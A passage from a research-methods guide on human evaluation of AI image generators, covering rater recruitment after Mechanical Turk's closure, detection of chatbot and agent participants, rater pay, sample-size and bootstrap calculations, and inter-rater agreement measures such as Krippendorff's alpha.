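The survey included written answers, so the 83.7% doesn't show how many image ratings would have come from a machine. The survey's multiple-choice comprehension question is more relevant to images. Across both platforms, only 67.4% of suspected AI users passed it, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though leading chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin therefore think that some participants had a chatbot write their text but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. Those people would be poor judges of images even if they rated them without a chatbot.

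When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for another 51 Mechanical Turk workers, suspected AI use fell, but 29.4% of them gave useless or unrelated answers. Speed was a poor guide to AI use, because suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, although this difference could be due to chance.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). News of the full closure came in late August, and the platform shut on 30 September. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason and named no official replacement. Nobody outside the company knows how much the poor data contributed to the closure. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers'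 group Turkopticon, told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years as Amazon put fewer resources into it and workers moved to competitors.

### AI help and AI agents on other platforms

The best evidence on AI help elsewhere comes from records of what people did. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the two by time. 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

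The true rate could be higher, because about three quarters of the participants also used other AI services more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues didn't have their histories from those services. But it could be lower among Prolific members as a whole, since the study included only regular ChatGPT users.

Image studies can also be affected, since about 53% of the assisted submissions involved AI help with choices, ratings or exact answers. These made up roughly 0.5% of all submissions. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers checks only open-ended text, so it would miss help with a rating. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, almost the same as the 99.7% for the rest. If researchers approve nearly everything, a high approval rate is weak evidence that a worker is reliable, which may also explain why the 99% condition did poorly on Mechanical Turk.

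An AI agent goes further than a chatbot by operating the browser and completing the whole study by itself. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that even free agents could complete a survey, and that no single check reliably caught all the agents they tested. How many are actually taking part is less certain, because the two largest comparisons disagree:

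- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11–16% on Mechanical Turk as agents and 1% or fewer everywhere else. Those it flagged behaved more like old-fashioned bots than like chatbots.
- *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) used a different set of tests on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people whom the researchers tested in person.

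The low figures come from a study funded by a company with a commercial interest in the result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company, Prolific, also employs two of the study's authors and supplied the detector. In a trial, the detector correctly classified all 249 surveys, 125 completed by agents and 124 by people, but outside researchers can't examine it. The high figures may count some people as agents, because people can fail the tests too. A distracted person at home may fail more often than someone who knows a researcher is in the room.

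Both studies found large differences between platforms, so the choice of platform matters more than any average across them. The Prolific-funded study also found that variation in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents or AI help did.

Planted test questions are designed to catch careless people, and an AI agent that can interpret pictures may pass them easily, so researchers need a separate check for agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that used Prolific, cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents but 17% of agents passed a video-based check. Such checks quickly become outdated, so researchers should try them on current agents shortly before the study begins.

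### Where to find raters now

Developers who used Mechanical Turk now have to choose between sources that suit quite different tasks.

| Source | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Research panels such as Prolific | Careful ratings from hundreds of people | Higher price per answer |
| Marketplaces that combine many panels | Large or unusual samples | Lower and less predictable quality |
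| Short tasks inside mobile apps | Huge numbers of quick votes | Only seconds of attention, often on a small screen |
| Managed annotation companies | Long tasks that need training and feedback | Cost, and less contact with the raters |
| Students | Pilots and tasks taught in person | Narrow range of ages and backgrounds |
| Experts | Flaws that require special knowledge | Few people, who are hard to recruit |

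Panels that recruit and manage their own members did best in the Prolific-funded comparison, followed by hybrids and then marketplaces. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) also found that participants from Prolific or CloudResearch, another panel company, were more likely to pass attention checks and follow instructions than Mechanical Turk workers or undergraduates.

Paying more per answer can reduce the cost of each usable answer. If an answer costs 6 cents but only half are usable, each usable answer costs 12 cents. At 10 cents with 95% usable, each usable answer costs about 10.5 cents. The Prolific-funded study likewise reports that the direct panels were the most economical when it counted only data of adequate quality.

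Most of Mechanical Turk's filters have rough equivalents on a panel. Prolific lets researchers select people by approval rate and by characteristics such as first language and country of residence. Masters status has no exact equivalent, but researchers can approximate it by running a paid qualification task and inviting back those who pass.

App users, such as those in Rapidata's benchmark, can supply far more votes than a panel, but their quick votes are better suited to first impressions than to checking details such as hands. The Decoder reports that AI laboratories now tend to use companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts for difficult judgements. Recruiting experts without such a company is slow. For *Generative Gap Filling*, the researchers kept 465 Prolific participants after an attention check but found only 48 lawyers and judges, mostly through alumni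 contacts.

### Small trained groups instead of crowds

Many researchers now avoid open crowds altogether. At least seven image-evaluation papers from 2026 relied on groups of between 5 and 80 people for some or all of their human judgements. Zheng and colleagues used five people, *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues) five, Eldesokey and colleagues six, *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* 12, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues) 15, Sheng and colleagues 20, and Li and colleagues 80. These papers are not a systematic sample, and some researchers still use crowds. Guimarães and Perona, for example, recruited 249 people on Prolific the same year.

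A small group can learn long guidelines, ask questions and correct its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues' 15 annotators had experience with generated images and wrote questions and answers about what each image showed. At least three others checked each item, and the team revised any that caused disagreement. In *KnowVis*, which tests whether images are factually correct, five annotators independently answered 288 yes-or-no questions. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77, and they were unanimous on 83% of the questions. An open crowd would struggle to match that agreement on questions such as how a lens bends light.

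Trained annotators agree partly because of their training. If the guidelines treat every blurred background as a flaw, all the annotators may mark it, even though most people would not mind. When a team settles disagreements by discussion, the final labels also do not show how often its members initially disagreed.

Zhao and colleagues also tested five experts who had no part in writing the questions. On questions about what an image showed, each expert matched the official answers between 79.6% and 80.6% of the time. Some of the mismatches must be the experts' mistakes, but others may have occurred because the annotators had settled on one reading of an ambiguous image.

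Small groups of raters also limit how much a study can cover. For the open-ended part of their benchmark, Yu and colleagues collected human ratings on only 100 of 550 prompts, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences between generators. In a group of five, one person with unusual taste supplies a fifth of the answers. This matters little when raters are counting fingers, but a study of which images people find attractive needs a larger and more varied group.

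### Pay and treatment of raters

A piece rate's hourly equivalent is the reward per task multiplied by the number of tasks a worker can finish in an hour. In Otani and colleagues' main study, the median task took 18 seconds and paid $0.05, which works out to 200 tasks and $10 an hour. Half of the tasks took longer and so paid less per hour. The calculation also leaves out the time workers spent looking for tasks.

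Piece rates pay careful workers less per hour. The filter experiment paid $0.04 per task. The careless group, at 12 seconds a task, earned the equivalent of $12 an hour, while the Masters, at 25 seconds, earned $5.76. A researcher who wants careful answers should base the reward on the time a careful person needs. At $12 an hour, a 25-second task should pay 8.3 cents.

Other image studies paid similar or lower wages. Maluleke and colleagues paid an average of $8.71 an hour. *GANalyze* paid $0.50 for 100 pairs, each on screen for 1.6 seconds. If workers took one more second to answer each pair, they earned about $6.90 an hour. By comparison, Xu and Malkin's survey paid $15 an hour, and *Generative Gap Filling* about $12.

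On Mechanical Turk, a rejected task cost the worker a few cents and also lowered their approval rate. A worker with 5,000 approved tasks and no rejections would drop to 98.8% if one requester rejected a batch of 60, and would no longer qualify for tasks that required 99%. Screening rules can flag good answers by mistake, so it is fairer to pay for doubtful answers and exclude them from the analysis. Xu and Malkin paid all their survey participants, including those they suspected of using AI.

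Raters may also see disturbing images, sometimes without warning, because a generator can produce violent or sexual content from a harmless prompt. Otani and colleagues required consent to potentially offensive content in every study because they didn't know everything their images contained. Zhao and colleagues deliberately included about 1,400 unsafe prompts to test whether AI models could recognise harmful images. A consent form is the minimum for such work. Researchers can also automatically filter out the worst images unless the study is about them, blur the rest until the rater chooses to look, and let people stop at any point with full pay.

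Some of the harm to workers came from the platform itself. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), a former full-time worker who became an organiser with Turkopticon describes mass rejections of completed work and suspensions by faulty algorithms. Security systems could also ban people for sharing an internet address with a relative in the same home. Researchers who screen by address can make the same mistake, so they should look more closely at raters who share an address instead of excluding them automatically.

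Kauffman took up the work in 2015 because an illness forced her to work from home. She rejects the argument that workers freely chose the low pay. She says only a fraction of workers saw the banner announcing the closure, and most of those she encountered learned of it from one another. Amazon emailed workers on 27 August, about a month before the platform closed, thanking them for their contributions and urging them to update their payment details.

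## Deciding how many images and raters to use, and what to report

Even with careful, fairly paid raters, a study repeated with new images and new people will give a slightly different result. Before collecting any answers, researchers have to decide how much of this variation they can accept, because that choice determines how many images and ratings they need to pay for.

### Two sources of chance

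Chance affects a generator's score through the choice of images and the choice of raters. A generator may be good at dogs and bad at bicycles, so its score depends on how many bicycle prompts the researcher happened to pick. The same prompt also usually gives a different image each time. Raters differ in strictness, and any of them can overlook a flaw.

Suppose that a generator's images vary in quality with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Different people's ratings of the same image vary by 0.9 points. If a new person supplies every rating, the standard error, which is the typical error in the generator's average score, is

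√(0.8² ÷ number of images + 0.9² ÷ total number of ratings)

With 20 images and five ratings each, this comes to 0.20 points. Collecting 50 ratings of each image costs ten times as much and reduces the error only to 0.18, because the part that comes from the images doesn't change. Extra raters can correct one another's mistakes about an image, but they can't show how the generator would handle other prompts. Spending the same money on 200 images with five ratings each reduces the error to 0.06.

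Giving every generator the same prompts reduces the role of chance in a comparison, since a hard prompt tends to lower all the scores. Some chance remains because one generator may be better at drawing bicycles, for example, than another.

### Redrawing the captions and the ratings

Otani and colleagues used their Mechanical Turk ratings to test how using fewer captions would have affected their results. They drew random samples of different sizes from their 1,000 captions, 500 for each size, and calculated each generator's average fidelity and alignment on every sample. For each size, they then compared the ranges that held the middle 90% of each generator's averages. With few captions the ranges overlapped heavily, so a small study could have ranked the generators in the wrong order only because of the captions it used.

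The paper gives two different figures for how many captions are enough. Its review of earlier work cites this experiment as evidence that a stable ranking needs more than 500 samples, but its account of the experiment gives the number as more than 100 prompts. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are plausible because the number needed depends on the gap between the generators.

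The smallest gap between two generators was 0.37 points for fidelity and 0.18 for alignment. The paper's statistics imply that the scores of individual images had a standard deviation of about one point. The 90% ranges of the closest pair would then stop overlapping at roughly 70 captions for fidelity and 330 for alignment, so 100 captions would be enough for fidelity but far too few for alignment. Halving the gap quadruples the number needed, so generators 0.09 points apart would need about 1,300. On another collection, LAFITE and CogView2 scored 3.48 and 3.49 for alignment, and even 1,337 prompts were too few to separate them.

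To study the effect of the number of raters, Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images (a real photograph and a Stable Diffusion image for each of 13 captions). They then drew a few ratings per image at random, again 500 times. With so few ratings, Stable Diffusion's images sometimes beat the real photographs on alignment.

The experiment used 13 captions chosen because raters in a pilot disagreed about them, so it probably overstates how many ratings an ordinary image needs. For some images the ratings formed several clusters, in which case the average may not match anyone's opinion. Because the captions stayed the same throughout, the experiment doesn't show how much a different 13 would have changed the result. In a real study, the result depends on chance in both which ratings are collected and which captions are used.

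For studies with few ratings per image, the paper suggests a rule of thumb of trusting a difference only if it exceeds 0.5 points. The rule is easy to apply but unreliable for very small and very large samples. With ten images per generator and scores that have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45, so a gap of 0.5 could easily be chance. With 1,000 captions, Stable Diffusion trailed the real photographs by 0.43 points on alignment, which is below the threshold but far too large to be chance. The paper also recommends two better guides, a significance test and an effect size, which expresses the difference in standard deviations.

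### How many votes a comparison needs

For pairwise votes, researchers can calculate the sample size in advance. They choose the smallest difference they care about and the power they want, meaning the chance that the study will detect a difference of that size if it exists. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation:

number of votes ≈ (a + b)² ÷ (4 × d²)

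Here d is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. The value of a is 1.96 for a 5% risk of declaring a winner between two equal generators, and b is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. If the true win rate is 55%, d is 0.05, and 80% power requires (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (4 × 0.05²), or about 780 votes.

| True win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 66 |
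| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,100 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |

The formula counts only votes that have a winner, and ties are most common when generators are close in quality. In data from a public site for comparing chatbots, Lee found that the typical share of ties was 11% overall but 21% for closely matched pairs. At 21%, the researcher would need about 990 votes to get 780 with a winner.

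Lee advises running a pilot with 30 to 100 votes and putting the win rate into the formula. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate from 50 votes implies a study of about 730 votes at 90% power. But a win rate from 50 votes has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true rate could be 70%, which would require 66 votes, or 50%, in which case there is no difference to detect. It is safer to base the study size on a difference that would matter in practice, and to use the pilot to find confusing questions and measure how long the task takes.

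A study that is too small will usually miss a real difference between two generators. If the true win rate is 55%, a study with 200 independent votes has only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference. Lee warns against treating an inconclusive result as evidence that two generators are equally good. When such a study finds a winner, it exaggerates the lead, because with 200 votes only a win rate of about 57% or more counts as significant. To claim that two generators are practically equal, a researcher should define "practically equal" beforehand, for example as a win rate between 47% and 53%, and show that the whole confidence interval falls inside that range.

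Ratings have the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated studies of generated text and found that the most common design at one major conference, three workers and 100 items, could reliably detect only large differences. With typical variation between ratings, the difference had to be at least 20% of the scale, or 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. All the gaps between neighbouring generators in the study by Otani and colleagues were smaller.

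### A worked budget

The 780 figure assumes that votes are independent, but votes on the same pair of images are not. If one image has a badly deformed face, most people who see the pair will vote against it, so the fifth vote adds much less information than the first. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence. It is 0 if votes on the same pair are no more alike than votes on different pairs, and 1 if everyone who sees a pair votes the same way. When the generators are about equal overall, a correlation of 0.3 means that two people who see the same pair agree about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for independent votes.

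The number of votes has to increase by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (votes per pair − 1) × correlation

With five votes per pair and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The study now needs 780 × 2.2 ≈ 1,720 votes, or five on each of 344 pairs. At 18 seconds a vote, the median in the main study by Otani and colleagues, the votes take 8.6 hours. At $12 an hour, they cost about $103 before the platform's fees.

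Both the 18 seconds and the correlation are assumptions that a pilot should check. Otani and colleagues' raters judged single images, and comparing two may take longer. But Guimarães and Perona found in piloting that people needed about 25 minutes for 100 single images, including the instructions, or 15 seconds per image.

The next table keeps the same target, 80% power for a 55% win rate, and changes the number of votes per pair.

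| Votes per pair | Design effect | Pairs needed | Total votes | Pay to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 780 | 780 | $47 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 416 | 1,248 | $75 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 344 | 1,720 | $103 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 262 | 5,240 | $314 |

One vote per pair is cheapest if prompts are plentiful and images cost little to generate, but the researcher then can't measure how much raters agree or tell a careless vote from an unusual opinion. Three to five votes per pair are a reasonable compromise. The study needs at least about 234 pairs (780 × 0.3) to reach the target, however many votes each pair gets, so 100 prompts are too few.

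Ignoring the correlation makes results look more certain than they are. A developer who treats the 1,720 votes as independent will report a margin of error of 2.4 points instead of 3.5, and declare a winner between two equal generators about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The same problem affects the narrow win on street scenes (56.16%) in the study by Hepburn and colleagues. With five votes per image and a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error would be about 6.5 points instead of 4.4, so the preference could be chance.

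A simple remedy is to reduce the votes on each pair to one verdict. *Alchemist* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for image generators, took the majority vote of three professional assessors and then used a test that counted each pair once. This ignores the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 result but avoids overstating the evidence. However, *Alchemist* ran separate tests for four criteria. If two generators are equal on all four and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests corrects for this.

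Studies outside image generation disagree about whether to spend money on more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what a study is meant to measure. Adding new items helps most when estimating an average or a win rate, but measuring the full range of opinion on each item requires many people to judge it.

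The same is true when each image needs a dependable score of its own, for example to train an automatic judge. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a collection of rated images and videos, used at least three raters on average for training items and 12 for test items. The International Telecommunication Union suggests 15, but the collection's creators considered this impractical for a project that already cost about $150,000.

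### Calculating the margin of error

Once the votes are in, researchers can estimate the margin of error from the data by bootstrapping. This method treats the study as a miniature of the wider world and repeatedly draws imaginary new studies from it. Suppose that 86 raters each cast 20 of the 1,720 votes. To account for both sources of chance, the researcher resamples the images and the raters together:

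1. Draw 344 pairs at random from the original 344, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 86 raters from the original 86 in the same way.
3. Count each vote as many times as its pair came up multiplied by the number of times its rater came up. If the pair came up twice and the rater three times, the vote counts six times.
4. Calculate the win rate.
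5. Repeat all this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the win rates.

Drawing individual votes instead would treat all 1,720 as independent and make the range too narrow. If a study has several images per prompt, the researcher should draw whole prompts and keep their images together. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), which tests images that contain long passages of text, did this to put a 95% interval around the agreement between human and automatic rankings. It used 100 prompts, nine generators and three ratings per image.

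Differences between raters matter more than many analyses assume. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that followed each rater's habits from item to item with simulations that ignored them. Including these habits made differences between models look less certain. It also raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Bootstrapping can't make up for having very few raters, because a group of three, for example, reveals little about how much raters in general differ.

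A mixed-effects model is an alternative that estimates the separate influences on each rating:

rating = overall average + generator + prompt + rater + generator's strength on this prompt + leftover error

The researcher is mainly interested in the generator term. The model treats the prompts and raters as random samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. If one generator's images went mostly to lenient raters, the model can correct for it, as long as those raters also rated other generators' images. Otani and colleagues found some people whose average ratings were unusually high or low, although fewer stood out after the ratings were adjusted for the images each person had received. A similar model for votes predicts the chance that one generator wins.

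When fitting a mixed-effects model, it is easy to forget the term for a generator's strength on a particular prompt. Omitting it amounts to assuming that the same prompts are hard for all generators, and can make the margin of error too small. Mixed-effects models handle uneven data well but depend on more assumptions than bootstrapping, so the bootstrap is usually the better choice for a simple comparison.

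The study by Guimarães and Perona shows why a margin of error is useful. They compared five ways of producing images with each of three generators, using the same 553 prompts, and concluded that their own method was the best on all three. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, raters judged that 84.1% of their method's images matched the prompts, compared with 83.7% for the closest rival, a difference of two images. They report no margins of error, but a lead this small is no evidence that the method is better on that generator. Its leads on the other two were about three points, or 17 images each, which is more encouraging but could still be chance.

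### What published papers leave out

Readers can do such checks only if a paper reports the necessary numbers. Otani and colleagues surveyed text-to-image papers, mostly from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. The table shows which details were reported in the 20 papers that used human raters.

| Detail | Papers that reported it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Question and answer options | 20 |
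| Number of samples judged | 18 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
| Instructions to raters | 5 |
| Number of ratings per sample | 4 |
| Pay | 3 |
| Entry conditions for raters | 2 |
| Agreement between raters | 0 |

Many of the papers also used fewer than 100 samples per generator. According to *It Takes Two to Tango* (2025), the very influential 2022 paper on latent diffusion borrowed another team's protocol, in which 50 people each compared 50 pairs, but didn't give its own number of raters or comparisons. *It Takes Two to Tango* reports that in its own study, for each of three generators, 33 participants made 25 comparisons each, for a total of 2,475.

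Nobody seems to have repeated the survey for image papers from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much reporting has improved. Surveys of neighbouring fields found similar gaps. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on generating video, of which 44 used only automatic measures and only two checked whether their raters agreed. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) found that, of 94 captioning papers with human evaluation, 19 reported statistical significance and six reported agreement between raters.

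The most recent evidence, from *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), concerns text. The study checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 details about their human evaluations, and the typical paper reported seven. The number of samples appeared in 85% of papers, the number of raters in 77%, agreement in 46% and pay in 29%. Only 9% reported statistical measures, and none had used a power calculation to choose its sample size. Mei and colleagues gave credit for even incomplete information, so fewer papers reported these details in full. These papers reported agreement much more often than the older image papers did, but they come from a different field, so this doesn't show that image researchers have improved.

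Some image papers from 2026 report much more. *TerraVis* (2026), which tests whether images are consistent with the real world, reports the number of ratings (13,500, three per image), the platform, the entry conditions for raters, the pay (about $0.08 per rating), the interface and the agreement between raters. Yu and colleagues calculated agreement from the scores their raters gave independently, before anyone reviewed the disagreements.

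### A reporting checklist

Otani and colleagues published a template for reporting, and Mei and colleagues showed that most of the essentials fit in a paragraph. The following list combines their main points with the statistical details that a reader needs to judge the result:

1. The source and number of prompts, the number of images per prompt, and any selection of images.
2. The generators' versions and settings, and the size at which raters saw the images.
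3. The exact question, answer options and instructions, with a screenshot.
4. The number of ratings per image, the number of different raters, and the most that any one person supplied.
5. Where the raters came from, the entry conditions, the pay and the median time per task.
6. The rule for excluding answers, when the researchers set it, and how many answers it removed.
7. The reason for the sample size, including the smallest difference the study could reliably detect.
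8. The method of combining answers, and the agreement before any discussion.
9. The result with a margin of error that covers both images and raters.
10. The individual ratings, with raters' identities removed, so that others can repeat the analysis.

With invented results, the main text of a paper on the worked study could say:

> Each generator made one image for each of 344 prompts, drawn at random from a public collection, and nobody selected or rejected images. On Prolific, 86 English-speaking adults each compared 20 pairs for $1.20, about $12 an hour at a median of 18 seconds per pair. Five people answered "Which image matches the description better?" for each pair, with left and right assigned at random. The sample size gave 80% power to detect a 55% win rate, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same pair. New raters replaced three people who failed the test questions,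 under a rule set in advance. Generator B won 55.9% of the votes (95% interval 52.4% to 59.4%, from a bootstrap over pairs and raters). Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30.

An appendix could then hold the screenshot, the full instructions, the generators' settings and a link to the individual votes.

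## Measuring how far raters agree

In the invented study above, the alpha of 0.30 corresponds to about 65% agreement between two people who saw the same pair. The percentage looks much better than the alpha because it includes the 50% agreement that people would reach by tossing coins.

### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Suppose Ana and Ben each check 100 images and call 90 of them good and 10 flawed. If they assigned these answers at random, both would say "good" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the images and "flawed" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82 images on average. If they actually agree on 84, that is only two more than expected by chance.

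Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters sort items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ana and Ben's kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. They agree that 82 images are good and 2 are flawed. Only one of them flagged each of the other 16, so a developer looking for flawed images would get quite different lists from Ana and Ben.

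Real studies also report high percentage agreement alongside a much lower alpha. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of hateful images of human-like animals and other characters, the first two annotators gave the same label to 96.0% of the images, but alpha was only 0.562. These two figures imply that about 95% of all answers were the same label. In *RealityBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models document physical work, raters agreed 88% of the time on one set of frames and 78% on another. The alphas were 0.53 and 0.56 respectively, so the first set had no lead by that measure.

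When nearly every image deserves the same answer, a few disagreements can sharply lower kappa and alpha, which correct for chance agreement. If every rater calls every image good, chance agreement is 100% and neither measure can be calculated, even if the raters are right. It is best to report both raw and corrected agreement, as *AnimalFarm* does.

### Calculating alpha by hand

Cohen's kappa is limited to two raters and, in its basic form, treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows for missing answers and can count a near miss as a small disagreement:

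alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same image. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two ratings in the study, whichever images they belong to. For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often square the differences so that large ones count more.

Suppose three raters score four images for fidelity. The last column compares Ana with Ben, Ana with Chloe, and Ben with Chloe.

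| Image | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Street | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

The 12 squared differences add up to 8, so the observed disagreement is 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference over all 66 possible pairs of the 12 ratings. Nine of these pairs are equal, 24 differ by one point, 17 by two, 12 by three and 4 by four. Their squared differences add up to 24 + 68 + 108 + 64 = 264, so the expected disagreement is 264 ÷ 66 = 4.0. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67 ÷ 4.0 = 0.83.

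Alpha drops sharply, to 0.23, if only exact matches count as agreement, because 8 of the 12 same-image pairs differ (67%), compared with 57 of all 66 pairs (86%). A paper should therefore state which version of alpha it used.

In *DiffAuction* (Su, Si and Wang, 2026), five trained annotators scored advertised products in generated images on four criteria, such as how recognisable the brand was. All five gave the same combined score only 42% of the time, yet alpha was 0.92. The combined score averages four ratings and can take 17 values, so even raters who nearly agree will often give different scores.

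Alpha also depends on which images the study includes. If the researcher drops the dog and the bicycle, the raters' observed disagreement stays at 0.67, but the expected disagreement falls to 1.13 because the remaining scores are all fairly high. Alpha falls from 0.83 to 0.41, although nobody has changed a rating. In *LogiStory* (2026), a study of image sequences that tell a story, 30 annotators compared eight methods, and alpha for aesthetic appeal was 0.60. For a subset of four methods it was 0.86, which the paper attributes to greater differences between their images. A researcher could also raise alpha by adding obviously terrible images, but the raters would be no better at telling two good generators apart.

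### Checking an agreement of 80.3%

Guimarães and Perona report 80.3% agreement on whether images matched their prompts. That figure could be as unimpressive as Ana and Ben's 84%, but the paper includes enough detail to check.

All three raters agreed on 80.3% of the images, a stricter measure than agreement between two raters. The vote on each of the other 19.7% was two to one, so two of the three pairs of raters disagreed. The observed disagreement between pairs is therefore 0.197 × 2/3, or 13.1%.

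The expected disagreement depends on how often raters said "yes". Averaged over all the generators and methods, the majority said "yes" for about 67% of the images. If 67% of individual votes were also "yes", two random answers would differ 2 × 0.67 × 0.33 = 44% of the time. With an observed disagreement of 0.131, alpha would then be about 1 − 0.131 ÷ 0.44 = 0.70. The paper doesn't give the share of individual "yes" votes, but the published results place it between 61% and 74%, which puts alpha between 0.66 and 0.72. Agreement was well above chance, since random answers would have been unanimous on only about a third of the images.

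Agreement may have been weaker for the best generator. By majority vote, about 82% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images matched their prompts. If raters were also unanimous on 80.3% of those images, alpha would be only about 0.55. As generators improve and "yes" becomes the usual answer, the same rate of unanimity becomes weaker evidence of agreement.

### What studies report

The table compares alphas from crowd workers in 2023 with those from smaller groups in 2026. PartiPrompts is a collection of prompts written to test image generators.

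| Study | Raters and task | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Otani and colleagues | Crowd workers, COCO captions | 0.41 fidelity, 0.48 alignment |
| Otani and colleagues | Crowd workers, PartiPrompts | 0.21 fidelity, 0.40 alignment |
| Otani and colleagues | Crowd workers, DrawBench | 0.13 fidelity, 0.19 alignment |
| Li and colleagues, *GenScale* | Nine raters, five-point rubric for the relative size of objects | 0.62 |
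| Yu and colleagues | Three trained raters, five-point rubrics for quality, beauty and satisfaction | 0.72 |
| Yu and colleagues | Five annotators, yes-or-no questions about facts | 0.77 |
| Su and colleagues | Five trained raters, five-point rubric for advertised products | 0.82 to 0.97 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Five annotators, checklists | 0.88 |

The crowds and the trained raters had different tasks and different images, and these differences seem to matter a great deal. The results therefore don't establish that crowds are unreliable and trained raters are reliable.

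The best evidence about how the task affects agreement comes from studies that kept the raters the same. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), which examines how generators handle things mentioned in a prompt, two people had a kappa of 0.86 when judging whether a given thing appeared in the image and 0.52 when judging whether it was "integrated" into the image. Integration is more a matter of degree than presence, which is close to a matter of fact. Using concrete wording and marking flaws on the image also raised agreement in the experiments described earlier.

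Difficult prompts probably lowered agreement too. Otani and colleagues suggest this explains the low values on DrawBench, where generators often failed badly and raters struggled with long or misspelt prompts. But their COCO study also included real photographs, which the other two did not. Average fidelity ranged from 1.77 to 4.49 on COCO but only from 1.82 to 2.87 on DrawBench, and this narrower range would have lowered alpha even if the raters had been equally consistent.

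Comparing DrawBench with PartiPrompts avoids this problem, because neither included photographs and the generators' average alignment scores covered about the same range on both. Alpha for alignment was 0.19 on DrawBench and 0.40 on PartiPrompts, which supports the explanation based on difficulty. Haste may also have contributed, since workers spent a median of 14 seconds per DrawBench task and 18 per PartiPrompts task, although the DrawBench prompts were supposed to be harder.

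The effect of training is the hardest to isolate, because most of the trained groups also had clearer questions. Written criteria don't guarantee high agreement. The nine raters in *GenScale* had a detailed rubric, and alpha was still 0.62. Some of the highest values may overstate how well outsiders would agree. Zheng and colleagues used raters from their own team, who may have shared an understanding of the questions. Yu and colleagues' three raters couldn't see one another's scores, but they could see an AI model's verdicts on the same image, which may have made their ratings more similar.

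### How many weak raters make a stable average

Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. All the crowd ratings in the table fail that standard. But the advice is mainly about whether one rater could replace another, and image studies usually average several raters' scores. An average can be much more dependable than the individual ratings.

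The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. If r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters per image, then

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

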